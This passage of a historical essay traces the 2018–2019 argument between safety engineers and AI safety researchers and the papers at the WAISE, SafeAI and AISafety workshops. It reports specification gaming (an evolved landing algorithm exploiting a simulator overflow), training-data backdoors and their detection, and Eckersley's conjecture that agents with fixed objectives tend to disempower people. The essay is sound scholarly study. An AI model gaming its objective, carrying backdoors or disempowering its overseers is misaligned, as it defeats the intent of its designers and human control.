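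Olwen Morgan replied within the hour and called the database an excellent contribution (Morgan, 2018). Morgan thought that only long lists of such "cock-ups" would let engineers spot where AI specialists had overreached.

### Ladkin's objection

Peter Ladkin, a professor in Bielefeld, was less impressed. Early on Saturday, Ladkin (2018) warned that the term "AI safety" might have nothing to do with safety "as we conceive it". As evidence he quoted a passage that sorts the field's problems by time horizon:

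- Short-term problems with deploying machine learning: data poisoning (tampering with the training data), training set inference (working out from a model what data it learned from), models that people cannot interpret, and undesirable bias.
- Mid-term problems with more powerful and more widely used systems: specifying and supervising reward-based learning at scale, preventing unwanted side effects, generalising safely outside the training domain, and keeping systems under human control.
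- Long-term problems with superintelligence: aligning a system with human values, and conserving that alignment while the system repeatedly improves itself.

Ladkin found nothing in the passage that tied these problems to harm to people or the environment, or to damage to things. Engineers usually use "safety" to mean avoiding such harm. He wondered whether the researchers were talking about reliability, meaning how likely a system is to meet its specification. He called this "the usual confusion", which he and others had been pointing out for three decades, and added that all the listed problems obviously affect reliability. A few hours later he told the list that he had expanded his note into a blog post.

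He did not say whose words he was quoting. Anyone who had followed Schaefer's links would assume they were Krakovna's, but they come word for word from *Conceptual issues in AI safety*, a post on another researcher's blog. Ladkin probably found that post through Krakovna's of 1 November, *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, which discusses it at some length.

Ladkin had chosen the blogger to represent people who use the term "AI safety", but the blogger shared some of his doubts about it. In a footnote on the short-term problems, the blogger suggests "machine learning security" as a more down-to-earth name for them. The blogger also writes that much safety research could just as well be called "doing machine learning better" or "better specifying the task", and that the word "safety" adds nothing. The blogger's main argument is that mid-term work may stop being useful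 if the technology changes, just as better ways of removing horse manure from 1890s New York did nothing to make cars safer.

The post also mentions harm, but not in the passage Ladkin copied. It quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who imagined a profit-maximising organisation, run by reinforcement learning, that extorts or manipulates people.

DeepMind's wording gives Ladkin better support. *How DeepMind Plans to Build Safe AI* (2018) quotes the company as saying that its safety research focuses on systems that "reliably function as intended". An engineer could easily read that as a definition of reliability. The words "as intended" make a difference, though, because a system can meet its specification without doing what anyone intended.

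### Morgan and Ladkin on where to start

Around midday on Saturday, Morgan told Ladkin that he was "missing the wood for the trees". Morgan argued that engineers could not devise systematic countermeasures until they could classify the ways in which AI goes wrong, which they could hardly do yet, and that they needed experience of failures first.

Ladkin answered, "Not at all." IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, already requires anyone who wants to use a deep neural network for a particular function of a particular system to show that the resulting risk is acceptable. If it is not, the engineer removes the network or reduces the risk some other way. Ladkin wrote that these choices concern safety and have little to do with reliability.

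His example came from aviation. In July 1989 United Airlines flight 232 lost the use of all its control surfaces, and the crew tried to land it at Sioux City, Iowa, using only the power of two engines. NASA and Boeing later flew an MD-11 airliner with a neural network in its flight controls. The pilot moved the control column as usual, and the system turned commands for pitch, bank and yaw into differences in engine thrust. The experiment succeeded, and NASA did something similar with a fighter.

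Ladkin drew a few rules from this research. A network that engineers train once and then freeze may be acceptable, if they can handle the Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a control system stays stable. A network that keeps training in flight is not acceptable, and one that does so unsupervised is out of the question for the foreseeable future. Airworthiness rules require a risk of the order of 10⁻⁹ for control systems, and nobody can show that for a network that keeps changing. Almost two years earlier, Winfield (2017) had explained in *Part 1* that anything a system learns after certification invalidates the certificate, because certification assumes that the system will never change. Bragg and Habli's safety argument, sketched at WAISE, was for a system that keeps learning, which would be unacceptable under Ladkin's rules.

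Morgan conceded that frozen networks might be the least risky, especially in a field as well studied as flight control, but asked how engineers would assess large rule-based systems, pattern recognition or genetic algorithms. All hazard analysis depends on identifying failure modes. AI is useful because it finds solutions that people don't, and for the same reason it can create risks that people never suspect and so never mitigate. Morgan therefore wanted a database of every case of an AI system behaving in a totally unexpected way, whether or not it was relevant to dependability.

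Ladkin could have answered that hazard analysis can also start from the harm. Engineers who ask what happens if an emergency brake responds too late will list that hazard whether the cause is a broken wire or a quirk of a trained network. Unfamiliar AI behaviour therefore leaves their list of hazards mostly intact, but it makes their list of causes less reliable. That also undermines their estimates of how likely each hazard is, which Ladkin's criterion depends on. His rule works if engineers know they can't estimate the risk, because they then leave the network out, but Morgan was worried about engineers who wrongly believe they can.

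Krakovna's database would meet only part of Morgan's need. It covers systems that gamed an objective, so it would not include the Tesla that failed to recognise a crossing truck. It also does not record how many systems behaved well, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

In a side conversation about e-mail filters, John Spriggs of the British air traffic company NATS asked members to avoid engineering language because his IT department kept blocking the list's messages. Hills (2018) suggested that somebody write a translation guide between engineering and IT, and suspected it would contain more than a little truth.

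### Systems that obeyed their rules

On Monday, Dariusz Walter (2018) wrote that, judging by the database's brief descriptions, none of the systems had broken any rule that its developers had set. He wrote that they "definitely seem to be reliable" and found their solutions ingenious. He attributed the faults to how people had described the environment in which a system developed and to the rules or cost functions they had written for it to satisfy.

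He then asked what would happen if some of those rules were safety requirements. A machine that must not harm people might detect harm through a thermal sensor whose readings should stay within certain limits. It could satisfy that requirement by killing someone and keeping the body at the right temperature in a slow cooker. Walter concluded that developers would have to specify a simulated environment as carefully as the safety requirements before they could begin to claim safety. For a machine in the real world, they would have to translate each requirement into something its sensors can measure.

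This is the thread's most direct answer to Ladkin, since a system that always meets its specification cannot have a reliability problem. Walter showed that unsafe and reliable AI exists, but the database is weak evidence that it is more common than the unreliable kind. Krakovna collected cases in which a system satisfied its literal objective, so Walter was bound to find that the systems had kept to their rules.

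Matthew Squair (2018) compared the problem of getting what you specify but not what you want to "The Monkey's Paw", a story about wishes that come true in horrible ways. He thought Nancy Leveson had made the general point in her book *Safeware* that engineers should always judge safety against what people desire, because the specification can be wrong.

Rob Alexander, one of the WAISE organisers, wrote that DeepMind's safety blog now called this the distinction between the "revealed" and "ideal" specifications. He added that the problem was not restricted to machine learning, or even to software, and that machine learning just provided new ways to bring it about.

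The blog post he linked, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini (Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*), was six weeks old. They divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Within specification, they distinguished three types, which Analytics India Magazine summarises as the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour. The ideal specification is what the designers want. The design specification is what they use to build the system, such as the objective function that a network optimises. The revealed specification is what the system actually does.

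Ladkin's question depends on the design specification, which Alexander left out. Engineers would call a system unreliable if its behaviour departed from its design specification. But a perfectly reliable system can still do the wrong thing if its design specification departs from the ideal one, which is what Squair and Walter were describing. Alexander's two specifications, ideal and revealed, cover both kinds of failure without separating them. DeepMind researchers had already separated them in experiments. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave the agent in each small test environment an observable reward, but scored its behaviour with a performance function hidden from it.

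Morgan replied to Alexander half an hour later, but on a different subject. Air Transat flight 236 had run out of fuel over the Atlantic and was lucky to reach the Azores. Morgan thought a very simple rule-based program that compared the remaining fuel with the flight plan would have warned the pilots early, and that engineers should take such easy gains before turning to "the AI hype-merchants". Bennett (2018) could imagine using AI to generate harsh tests for safety systems, but wanted the systems themselves to be as simple as possible. On Tuesday Squair agreed, citing "economy of mechanism", a design principle from computer security. This advice is sound for known hazards. But a fuel monitor works because someone already knows that fuel matters, so it does little about the unsuspected failures that Morgan had raised on Saturday.

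### One example in both vocabularies

Krakovna's database includes an experiment that Feldt published in 1998. He produced algorithms for landing aircraft with an evolutionary method, which generates many candidate programs, keeps those that score best and varies them. One algorithm created forces so large that they overflowed the simulator's arithmetic, so the simulator estimated them as zero and gave the algorithm a perfect score.

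In DeepMind's terms, the ideal specification is a landing that leaves the aircraft undamaged and the people in it unhurt. The design specification is a high score in the simulator, and the revealed specification is an algorithm that produces enormous forces. The algorithm's behaviour fully matches the design specification, so the failure is the mismatch between the design specification and the ideal one.

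A safety engineer would begin with the harm, which is injury to the people on board or damage to the aircraft. The hazard is an aircraft under more force than its structure can bear. The engineer would therefore require the force to stay below a stated limit and ask for evidence that the algorithm meets this requirement. Results from Feldt's simulator would not be acceptable evidence, because the simulator contains the fault, so the engineer would need an independent calculation or a physical test. Reliability is hardly relevant, since the algorithm met its specification.

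The engineer's account gives the developers something to check and shows that nobody was in danger while the algorithm ran only in a simulator. The AI researcher's account explains why the fault mattered so much. A human designer might never have come near the overflow, but a method that searches for high scores favours any candidate that happens to exploit it. An engineer who treats the simulator's error as a random fault, likely to matter only occasionally, would therefore underestimate the risk.

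### Which of the quoted problems are hazards

Ladkin's objection can be tested on the ten problems in the passage he quoted. For each problem, the table gives an illustrative path to harm and what that path requires.

| Problem | Possible path to harm | What the path requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone alters training images, and a car drives past stop signs | An attacker |
| Training set inference | A stranger learns from a hospital's model that a certain person was a patient | A definition of harm that includes loss of privacy |
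| Lack of interpretability | Engineers overlook a dangerous fault | Some other fault |
| Undesirable bias | A car's detector misses wheelchair users | A use in which errors can injure |
| Specifying and supervising rewards | A car penalised for following too closely exploits a weakness in its sensors | A flawed reward in a machine that can do damage |
| Unwanted side effects | A cleaning robot breaks a vase | Nothing more |
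| Generalising out of domain | A car trained on dry roads brakes too late on ice | Use in unfamiliar conditions |
| Keeping control | A factory robot keeps moving after the operator presses "stop" | Nothing more |
| Aligning a superintelligence | A very capable system pursues a harmful goal | That such a system exists, has that goal and can act on it |
| Conserving alignment | A system loses its safe goals as it improves itself | All of the above, and the ability to redesign itself |

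Six of the ten (data poisoning, bias, flawed rewards, side effects, unfamiliar conditions and loss of control) become ordinary hazards, or causes of hazards, once somebody specifies a machine and a place. Engineers would hand data poisoning to their security colleagues. The SCSC Newsletter (2024), a magazine for safety engineers, describes the traditional division, in which safety means freedom from accidental harm and security means protection from malicious harm. Lack of interpretability makes every other claim about a system harder to support, which matters to anyone writing a safety case, but it is not itself a hazard. Training set inference counts as a safety problem only if harm includes more than injury and damage.

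The charge of confusing safety with reliability is weaker. Poisoned data and unfamiliar conditions do make a system less reliable, but a model can meet its specification every time and still leak its training data. A robot can also meet its specification and still break vases if nobody specified that it shouldn't.

Ladkin was right that the passage leaves out the steps to harm. Seven of the table's ten rows depended on a car, a robot or a hospital that the blogger had not mentioned, and Ladkin's procedure begins with a specific system. Some AI safety researchers did define their field in terms of harm. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, a paper from the SafeAI workshop two months later, describes the field's subject as all possible dangers and harmful effects associated with AI. But *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) still found no consensus on what makes a research topic part of the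 field.

The two long-term problems are the hardest to restate. Engineers cannot estimate the risk of a system that has no design or chosen use, so under IEC 61508 they would have nothing to assess. They might still recognise the last problem in the table, conserving alignment through self-improvement. Bragg and Habli's safety argument needed a claim that a learning system introduces no new hazardous behaviour when it changes itself, and conserving alignment requires the same claim about a far more capable machine.

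## The SafeAI workshop at AAAI, January 2019

SafeAI, a second workshop on AI safety, met in Honolulu on 27 January 2019 as one of 16 workshops at AAAI-19. Safety engineers knew about it because Mario Gleirscher (2018), a visiting researcher in high-integrity systems at the University of York, had forwarded the call for papers to the System Safety list on 24 October 2018. Subscribers to the list began their argument about "AI safety" on 9 November, four days after the deadline for papers.

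### From a safety conference to an AI conference

Huascar Espinoza of CEA LIST was the only WAISE organiser who also organised SafeAI. His co-organisers were Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER in Cambridge, Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool, José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València, and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the arms and aerospace company Lockheed Martin. An early copy of SafeAI's *Call for Contributions* does not list Castillo-Effen, so he probably joined later. The five edited the workshop's papers, published as *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019). They all went on to work on a project to classify the field, as part of which *AI Safety Landscape* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020) called for more consensus on terminology.

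CSER took part because it wanted to embed safety in the wider field of AI and to have a place to publish good AI safety research (CSER, *SafeAI Workshop*, 2019). Both reasons favoured AAAI over an engineering conference. AAAI generally limited its workshops to between 25 and 65 participants, so the audience was probably a few dozen people. Many participants in AAAI workshops were generally invited, but the SafeAI organisers opened their workshop to everyone.

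The organisers wrote in the call that safety should be a design principle, not an option. They wanted to connect short-term with long-term issues and industry with academia. Their published topics lean further towards AI safety research than those in the WAISE call. Sorted in the same way, seven of the 18 come from AI safety research and six from safety engineering, compared with eight and ten of 29 at WAISE. AGI and corrigibility, meaning that a system does not resist correction by its operators, were now separate topics. Four of the five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* remained on the list, and safe exploration was dropped.

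### The programme

The organisers reported on the day in AI Magazine, in Barash, Castillo-Effen and colleagues (2019), *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2019 AAAI Conference*. They received 33 submissions and accepted 12 as papers for five sessions. They also count ten short papers for posters, but dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* lists only nine. The 12 papers, nine short papers and one printed talk make 22 contributions in the proceedings. The table sorts them by title and session.

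| Subject | Talk and session papers | Posters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, values and control of AI systems | Ethics and utility functions; side effects of planning; systems that people can interrupt; end-to-end alignment; neuropsychology and biological simulation | Addictive behaviour in learning agents | 6 |
| Attacks, security and privacy | Backdoors; adversarial patches; attacks and accountability | Private cooperation between cars; encrypted classifiers; defence against adversarial images | 6 |
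| Safety engineering | Operating conditions for automated vehicles; crash prediction; requirements for machine learning | Standards for evaluating machine learning | 4 |
| Planning and learning methods | Robot motion near people | Planning for urban driving; metrics for decision processes | 3 |
| Explanation and principles | None | Counterfactual explanations; links between AI principles | 2 |
| Survey of AI characteristics | One paper | None | 1 |

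The paper on side effects could also go under planning methods. Its title includes the name of one of the concrete problems, but Barash and colleagues say the paper deals with the consequences of planning with simplified models.

Two keynote speakers opened the morning and the afternoon. Sandeep Neema spoke about an "assured autonomy" programme at DARPA, the US military research agency, and Francesca Rossi of IBM spoke about "ethically bounded AI". CSER also lists talks by Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain on adversarial robustness and by Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London on reachability analysis, the formal study of which states a system can reach. Behzadan and colleagues had expected reachability analysis to be of limited use.

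Each session consisted of short pitches followed by a panel. The organisers put the alignment papers in a session on "New Paradigms in AI and AGI Safety" and the driving papers in another. Only the fourth session, on requirements and characteristics, paired a paper by safety engineers with one by AI safety researchers. In 2020 SafeAI focused more on engineering, with a session on assurance cases.

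### How much an automated vehicle must be tested for

Philip Koopman, the keynote speaker at WAISE, returned with a paper about testing. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) argued that confining a self-driving car to a mapped area, or "geo-fencing" it, is far from enough to make validation tractable. Developers usually limit the problem by choosing an operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to work. The US road safety agency had described such a domain by road types, geography, speeds, weather and "other domain constraints". Koopman and Fratrik knew from their own projects that the "other" constraints could fill a long list, which people without much experience would struggle to write.

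They arranged their own list along four axes:

- Operating conditions. Some regions have blue stop signs, and an evacuation before a hurricane can bring temporary traffic rules.
- Objects and events. The car should ignore a bouncing drink can but not a funeral procession, a herd of animals or a police officer who waves it over.
- Manoeuvres. Besides turns and lane changes, these include self-tests, refuelling, and what the car does after a crash so that rescuers are safe.
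- Fault management. A tyre bursts, insects cover a sensor, the map is out of date, or the training data have a gap.

For each combination across all four, engineers must either declare it outside the intended use or make sure the car handles it. Koopman and Fratrik warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely. For example, a combination that came up once in a million hours of driving would occur every ten days in a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drove an hour a day.

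Koopman and Fratrik do not answer the question in their title with a number, but their list gives an idea of the scale. It has 8 headings for operating conditions, 17 for objects and events, 4 for manoeuvres and 21 for faults. Taking one heading from each axis gives 8 × 17 × 4 × 21 = 11,424 combinations. The real number is far larger, because each heading covers many different conditions and several can apply at once. They leave open how to manage so many combinations without missing those that are dangerous even though each part is harmless. They also expect the list to be incomplete, and write that a car could pass on every item and still not be safe.

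Some of the items resemble problems from AI safety research. For example, the car must detect when it has left the conditions for which engineers validated it, which is close to distributional shift. Koopman and Fratrik do not use that term, and they cite no AI safety research. Their four references are two publications of the US road safety agency, slides from a German project on automated driving, and a news article about Tesla crashes. Engineers took up the list. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, part of its guidance on autonomous systems, repeats all eight headings for operating conditions.

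### Training data as requirements

Alec Banks and Rob Ashmore, of the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, started from the difficulty that Salay and Czarnecki had found in ISO 26262: nobody writes down in detail what a learned component should do. In conventional safety software, engineers break high-level requirements (what the software must do) down into low-level requirements (how to do it), which often include formulas that a programmer can turn directly into code. In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (2019), Banks and Ashmore proposed treating the training data as the low-level requirements, because the data largely determine how the trained system behaves.

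The aircraft software standard DO-178C asks engineers to check seven properties of low-level requirements, for instance that they are accurate, consistent and verifiable. Banks and Ashmore translated these into nine properties of training data. The data must:

1. reflect the intent of the high-level requirements;
2. contain no bias;
3. be sufficient;
4. be correct in form and meaning;
5. cover abnormal as well as normal situations;
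6. be consistent with each other;
7. conform to standards;
8. suit the computer that will run the system;
9. be verifiable.

They considered the last three to be the same as for ordinary software, and illustrated several of the others with a fictional drone that lands on rough ground. An ordinary aircraft detects a landing with a switch in its wheels, which would not work on rough ground. The drone instead uses a neural network that takes its acceleration, height and airspeed and classifies it as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. The network's developers record landings by a light aircraft and generate more data artificially from the recordings.

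To make the data sufficient, the developers look for weather or surfaces with few recorded landings, and may have to forbid flights in those conditions until they have more data. For abnormal situations, they include cases in which the altimeter reads 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing. It is reasonable to prepare for one failed sensor, but not for three at once. Consistency can be harder to achieve. On a wet surface, a very smooth landing may produce almost no acceleration and a false reading of great height, so the sensor data look like flight but the label is "landing". The developers may then need another sensor, since training can't separate two situations that look the same in the data.

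Banks and Ashmore used a table to show that each of the seven traditional properties corresponds to at least one of the nine new ones, and concluded that the nine are necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The table does not quite support this conclusion, because it shows only that the nine cover the standard's list. Covering the list would be enough only if learned software could not fail in new ways. Training data also specify behaviour less fully than a formula does, since two networks can fit the same examples and behave differently on inputs between those examples. Banks and Ashmore partly acknowledge this when they write that the learning algorithm and the network's structure matter too.

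Their ten references are mostly to standards and to work on safety engineering and machine learning, with none on alignment. One is to a paper on defences against data poisoning, written by Jacob Steinhardt, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and two colleagues.

### Why an AGI should not have a utility function

Peter Eckersley worked at the Partnership on AI, which brings together AI companies and civil society groups, and at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. Eckersley (2019) began *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* by agreeing with engineers about self-driving cars. The popular question of whom a car should hit if it cannot avoid everyone seems rather absurd to engineers, because their problem is to recognise pedestrians in noisy data. Koopman and Fratrik's list covers such situations in one line.

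Eckersley was interested in systems built to make decisions about lives, such as autonomous weapons, software that allocates doctors' time, or an open-ended AI that takes important actions without its designers' input. Developers usually give such a system an objective or utility function, which ranks any two outcomes as better, worse or equal. The ranking is transitive, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

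Philosophers who study the ethics of populations have proved that no such ranking can satisfy all of several principles that most people find compelling. Eckersley took his examples from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The simplest has four principles, and the table uses invented numbers for how well people's lives go to show how they conflict.

| World | Who lives in it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 people with excellent lives, at 100 |
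| 2 | The same 1,000 people at 101, and a vast number of others at 1, whose lives are barely worth living |
| 3 | As many people as in world 2, all at 2 |
| 4 | As many people as in world 2, all at 3 |

- World 2 is at least as good as world 1, because the original people are better off and the added lives are worth living.
- World 3 is at least as good as world 2 if the added group is large enough, because nearly everyone gains and the inequality disappears.
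- World 4 is better than world 3, because everyone is better off.
- World 1 is at least as good as world 4, because some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

Together, these judgements make world 1 better than itself. A function that ranks every pair of worlds must therefore break at least one of the four principles. Learning the function from people's choices doesn't help, because people comparing the worlds two at a time will express the same conflicting principles.

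Eckersley's solution was to let the system be uncertain about which outcome is better. In one version, the system may treat two worlds as incomparable. He proved that at least two of the comparisons in the cycle must then be uncertain. If the first three judgements above were all certain, they would imply that world 4 is better than world 1, which contradicts the fourth judgement.

In the other version, the system assigns a probability to each comparison. Eckersley showed that in a cycle of n principles, the probabilities of violating them cannot all be below 1/n. This follows because any complete ranking breaks at least one of the principles. If pᵢ is the probability that principle i fails, then

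p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≥ 1,

so the largest pᵢ is at least 1/n. For the four worlds, the system must accept at least a 25% chance of violating one of the principles.

The theorems support the claim that an exact ranking violates some intuition about populations, but the claim that such a ranking makes an AGI dangerous rests on two conjectures that Eckersley did not prove. Many AI safety researchers expect a powerful system with almost any fixed goal to find it useful to disempower people, since people might interfere with the goal. Eckersley thought this danger was closely tied to certainty. He conjectured that powerful agents with exact, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if those others threaten a wide range of objectives.

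One objection is that the theorems only show that one of the intuitions is wrong. The philosopher Michael Huemer has argued that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a small, very happy one. If he is right, world 4 is better than world 1, the cycle disappears, and a utility function can rank all four worlds. Eckersley replied that it would be irresponsible to build one of these answers into a system while philosophers are uncertain and there is no political consensus. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that Huemer is wrong, and a designer who agreed with him could still want an exact function.

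Eckersley said the largest difficulty with his proposal was that an uncertain system still has to act. One rule he suggested is to take the action most likely to be best if it beats the next best by some margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. Varshney had already discussed such handovers to people, as had Bragg and Habli, but Eckersley cited neither paper. His 44 references include no safety standards and nothing on hazard analysis. The closest is an article on how people become complacent when using automated systems.

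### A survey for researchers and developers

*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* came closest to connecting safety engineering with AI safety research. Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, two of the organisers, wrote it with Fernando Martínez-Plumed and Shahar Avin. They observed that AI safety researchers usually studied a problem in one kind of system, most often a reinforcement-learning agent. They wanted to show researchers which kinds of system had received little attention, and developers which design choices could avoid or reduce a danger.

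They began with ten characteristics that researchers already knew or strongly suspected to matter:

- Inside the system: whether people can interpret its goals and behaviour, whether it runs for long periods without a reset, whether it has a model of itself, and whether it tends to modify itself.
- From the environment to the system: whether it adapts to feedback, whether it can reach its own code or reward, whether it can change its own inputs and outputs, and whether an operator can intervene.
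- From the system to the environment: whether it can act physically, and whether people rely on it to prevent harm.

A second, more exploratory part covers eight broad types of characteristic: interaction, computation, integration, anticipation, supervision, modification, motivation and achievement. Under anticipation, for example, a system without a model of the world cannot foresee that an action will break something. A system that models people's beliefs can anticipate what they will do, but may also become better at deceiving them.

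Several entries would be familiar to safety engineers. The four warned that a late change to a system, just before deployment, can make all earlier validation worthless. They also discussed systems that keep learning in use, which Ladkin had ruled out for flight control. They agreed that such systems are risky, but wrote that forbidding this learning would make many applications impossible.

The survey also adds to the November debate about specifications by distinguishing the goal inside a system from the measure people use to judge its performance, and both from what people ultimately want. In a maze, for example, the system may try to get out as fast as possible while a competition scores it on how rarely it crosses the same square twice. The four noted that DeepMind's term "design specification" does not distinguish the internal goal from the external measure.

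Applied to Banks and Ashmore's drone, the survey would quickly rule out many concerns. A frozen network that classifies landings does not modify itself, pursue rewards or model its operators. Remaining questions include whether people can interpret it and whether anyone relies on it to prevent harm. A developer would learn which alignment problems to set aside, but not how many landings to record or what evidence would be enough. The survey would be more useful to researchers, and Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues continued in that direction with *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), which related kinds of AI system to particular safety problems.

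Of the four papers described here, this one draws most on both traditions. It cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Amodei and colleagues, and the blog post whose list of problems Ladkin had criticised in November. On the engineering side, it cites a survey of software verification and a 1995 paper on checking requirements while a system runs. It cites no safety standards and no work on hazard analysis or safety cases. The four also treated the training of operators as outside the system, whereas Leveson's followers consider operators part of it.

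### Security researchers as a third group

Six of the 22 contributions were about attacks, security or privacy. The same number were about goals and values, and fewer were about safety engineering. At WAISE, one paper in 17 had been about attacks. The best-paper award went to Bryant Chen and seven colleagues at IBM Research for a way to detect backdoors. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding examples with a secret mark to the training data, and the trained network then behaves normally until an input contains the mark. Their method, "activation clustering", groups the network's internal responses to its training examples so that the planted examples stand out. The other papers in the session were about patches that fool object detectors and about accountability when someone attacks a learned system.

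The organisers' list of topics did not mention attacks or security, though "training corruption" could include data poisoning. Researchers with papers on attacks could have submitted to two other AAAI workshops in Honolulu, one on AI for cyber security, whose organisers wanted papers on attacks against learning systems, and one on dependable and secure machine learning. Some may have chosen SafeAI because they considered attacks a safety problem, as the title of Goodfellow's talk, "Adversarial Robustness for AI Safety", suggests. Researchers who studied attacks were also more likely to be at an AI conference than at SAFECOMP.

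Security researchers also attended, so it is misleading to describe SafeAI as a meeting of two sides. They worry about people who want the system to fail, a problem safety engineers traditionally leave to them. The survey also excluded malicious use from its scope. But security researchers and safety engineers both examine systems that already exist, and a poisoned training set would undermine any safety case that relied on the data. Banks and Ashmore wanted developers to test for poisoning, and Koopman and Fratrik listed resistance to attack among the things a car must manage.

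## The AISafety workshop at IJCAI, August 2019

The third series, AISafety, began in Macao on 11 and 12 August 2019 as part of IJCAI-19. Its proceedings open with an invited paper by three safety engineers from the University of York. A session listed soon after it includes papers from DeepMind and from alignment researchers at Oregon State University and Berkeley. Neither WAISE nor SafeAI had published work from the two traditions so close together.

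### The call and the programme

CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) lists eight editors, who also organised the workshop. Four of them, Espinoza, Huang, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, had already organised SafeAI. The other four were Han Yu of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Cynthia Chen of the University of Hong Kong, Freddy Lécué of the electronics company Thales, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, who had spoken at the Pittsburgh meeting in 2016. CSER sponsored the workshop.

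The WAISE organisers had written that safety engineering would need revisiting. The AISafety organisers went further in their call, preserved in EasyChair's *AISafety 2019*, and described the foundations and assumptions of traditional safety engineering as "inadequate" for systems in which AI algorithms act on the physical world with growing autonomy. They also wanted to connect the problems of present-day systems with research on future ones, including AGI. Their 18 topics have the same balance as SafeAI's, with seven from AI safety research and six from safety engineering.

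The organizers planned to spend the first day on short pitches of the accepted papers, with a panel at the end of each session, and the second day on a project to map the field. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019) lists 21 papers.

| Part of the proceedings | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Invited talk | 1 | Safety assurance of autonomous systems |
| Safe learning | 2 | Clinical trials; value alignment |
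| Reinforcement learning safety | 4 | Side effects; conservative agency; corruption in decision processes; frameworks for safe AGI |
| Safe autonomous vehicles | 3 | Disturbed images; uncertain perception; detecting safety violations |
| Value alignment, ethics and bias | 4 | Checking adherence to values; ethical utility functions; driving dilemmas; biased data |
| Posters | 7 | Wireheading; empathic agents; commitments; attacks on learned policies; watermarks; missing data; system testing |

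At least seven of the 21 are AI safety research: the four on reinforcement learning, two on value alignment, and the poster on wireheading. That is a larger share than at either earlier workshop. At least four are safety engineering: the invited paper, two of the vehicle papers, and the poster on system testing.

The York engineers and the alignment researchers may not have attended on the same day. University of York's *AI Safety 2019* announced that John McDermid would present on the second day, while the pitches of accepted papers were on the first. Raja Chatila, who had sat on WAISE's steering committee, also spoke, on the human side of AI safety, and Robohub reproduces a 12 August post about his talk. The workshop was open to all, so people from either group could have stayed for both days.

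### A safety case that changes with the system

McDermid wrote the invited paper with two York colleagues, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli. Habli had also co-written the WAISE paper on reinforcement learning, whose safety argument depended on claims about how a system changes after deployment. *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2019) dealt with the same difficulty in fully autonomous and remotely operated systems. It proposed a framework in which machine learning provides some of the evidence for the safety case, so that engineers can update the case as the system's behaviour changes.

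Most engineers at the earlier workshops had treated machine learning as something that needed a safety case, but McDermid and his co-authors also wanted to use it to support safety cases. Before deployment, engineers have evidence from the design, such as hazard analyses, tests and simulations, and they must make assumptions about how people will use the system. Once the system is in use, its operating records show whether those assumptions were right. There may be too many records for anyone to read, but a learned model could find patterns in them.

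Suppose the engineers of the automatic emergency brake assumed, before the car went on sale, that drivers would brake for themselves in 90% of dangerous situations, leaving 10% to the automatic brake. A model trained on road records then shows that drivers who have had the system for a year brake in only 70%. The brake works as before, but three times as many dangerous situations now depend on it. The engineers would have to reassess every hazard whose risk they had estimated from the 90% figure, and perhaps add a requirement that the car keep its driver alert. With a fixed safety case, they might not learn about the change until they investigated accidents.

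Updating a safety case with operating data cannot provide the advance assurance about new behaviour on which Bragg and Habli's argument depended, because that behaviour can hurt people while the data accumulate. The data also provide little evidence about very rare accidents. Koopman and Fratrik's hypothetical fleet of 100,000 cars would take about 27 years to reach a billion hours. If the acceptable rate is one accident in a billion hours, as it roughly is for aircraft controls, engineers must rely mainly on evidence from the design. They also need reasons to trust the model that processes the records, since it too was trained on data that may no longer match road conditions.

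York's later work kept more of traditional safety engineering than the AISafety call might suggest. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu, Jia, Habli and colleagues hold that autonomy does not subvert existing safety processes, but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. The university still publishes similar advice, such as *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include McDermid, Habli and Rob Alexander, the WAISE organiser.

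### Relative reachability

Two of the four papers on reinforcement learning took up the cleaning robot's vase. Amodei and colleagues had suggested a penalty for changing the environment, but had not settled what the designer should compare the environment with or how to measure the difference. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, all of them at DeepMind, treated these as separate choices. The designer picks a baseline state, s′, and a deviation measure, d, which states how far the actual state s is from the baseline. At each step the agent's total reward is

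r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where r is the reward for the task and β is the weight of the penalty.

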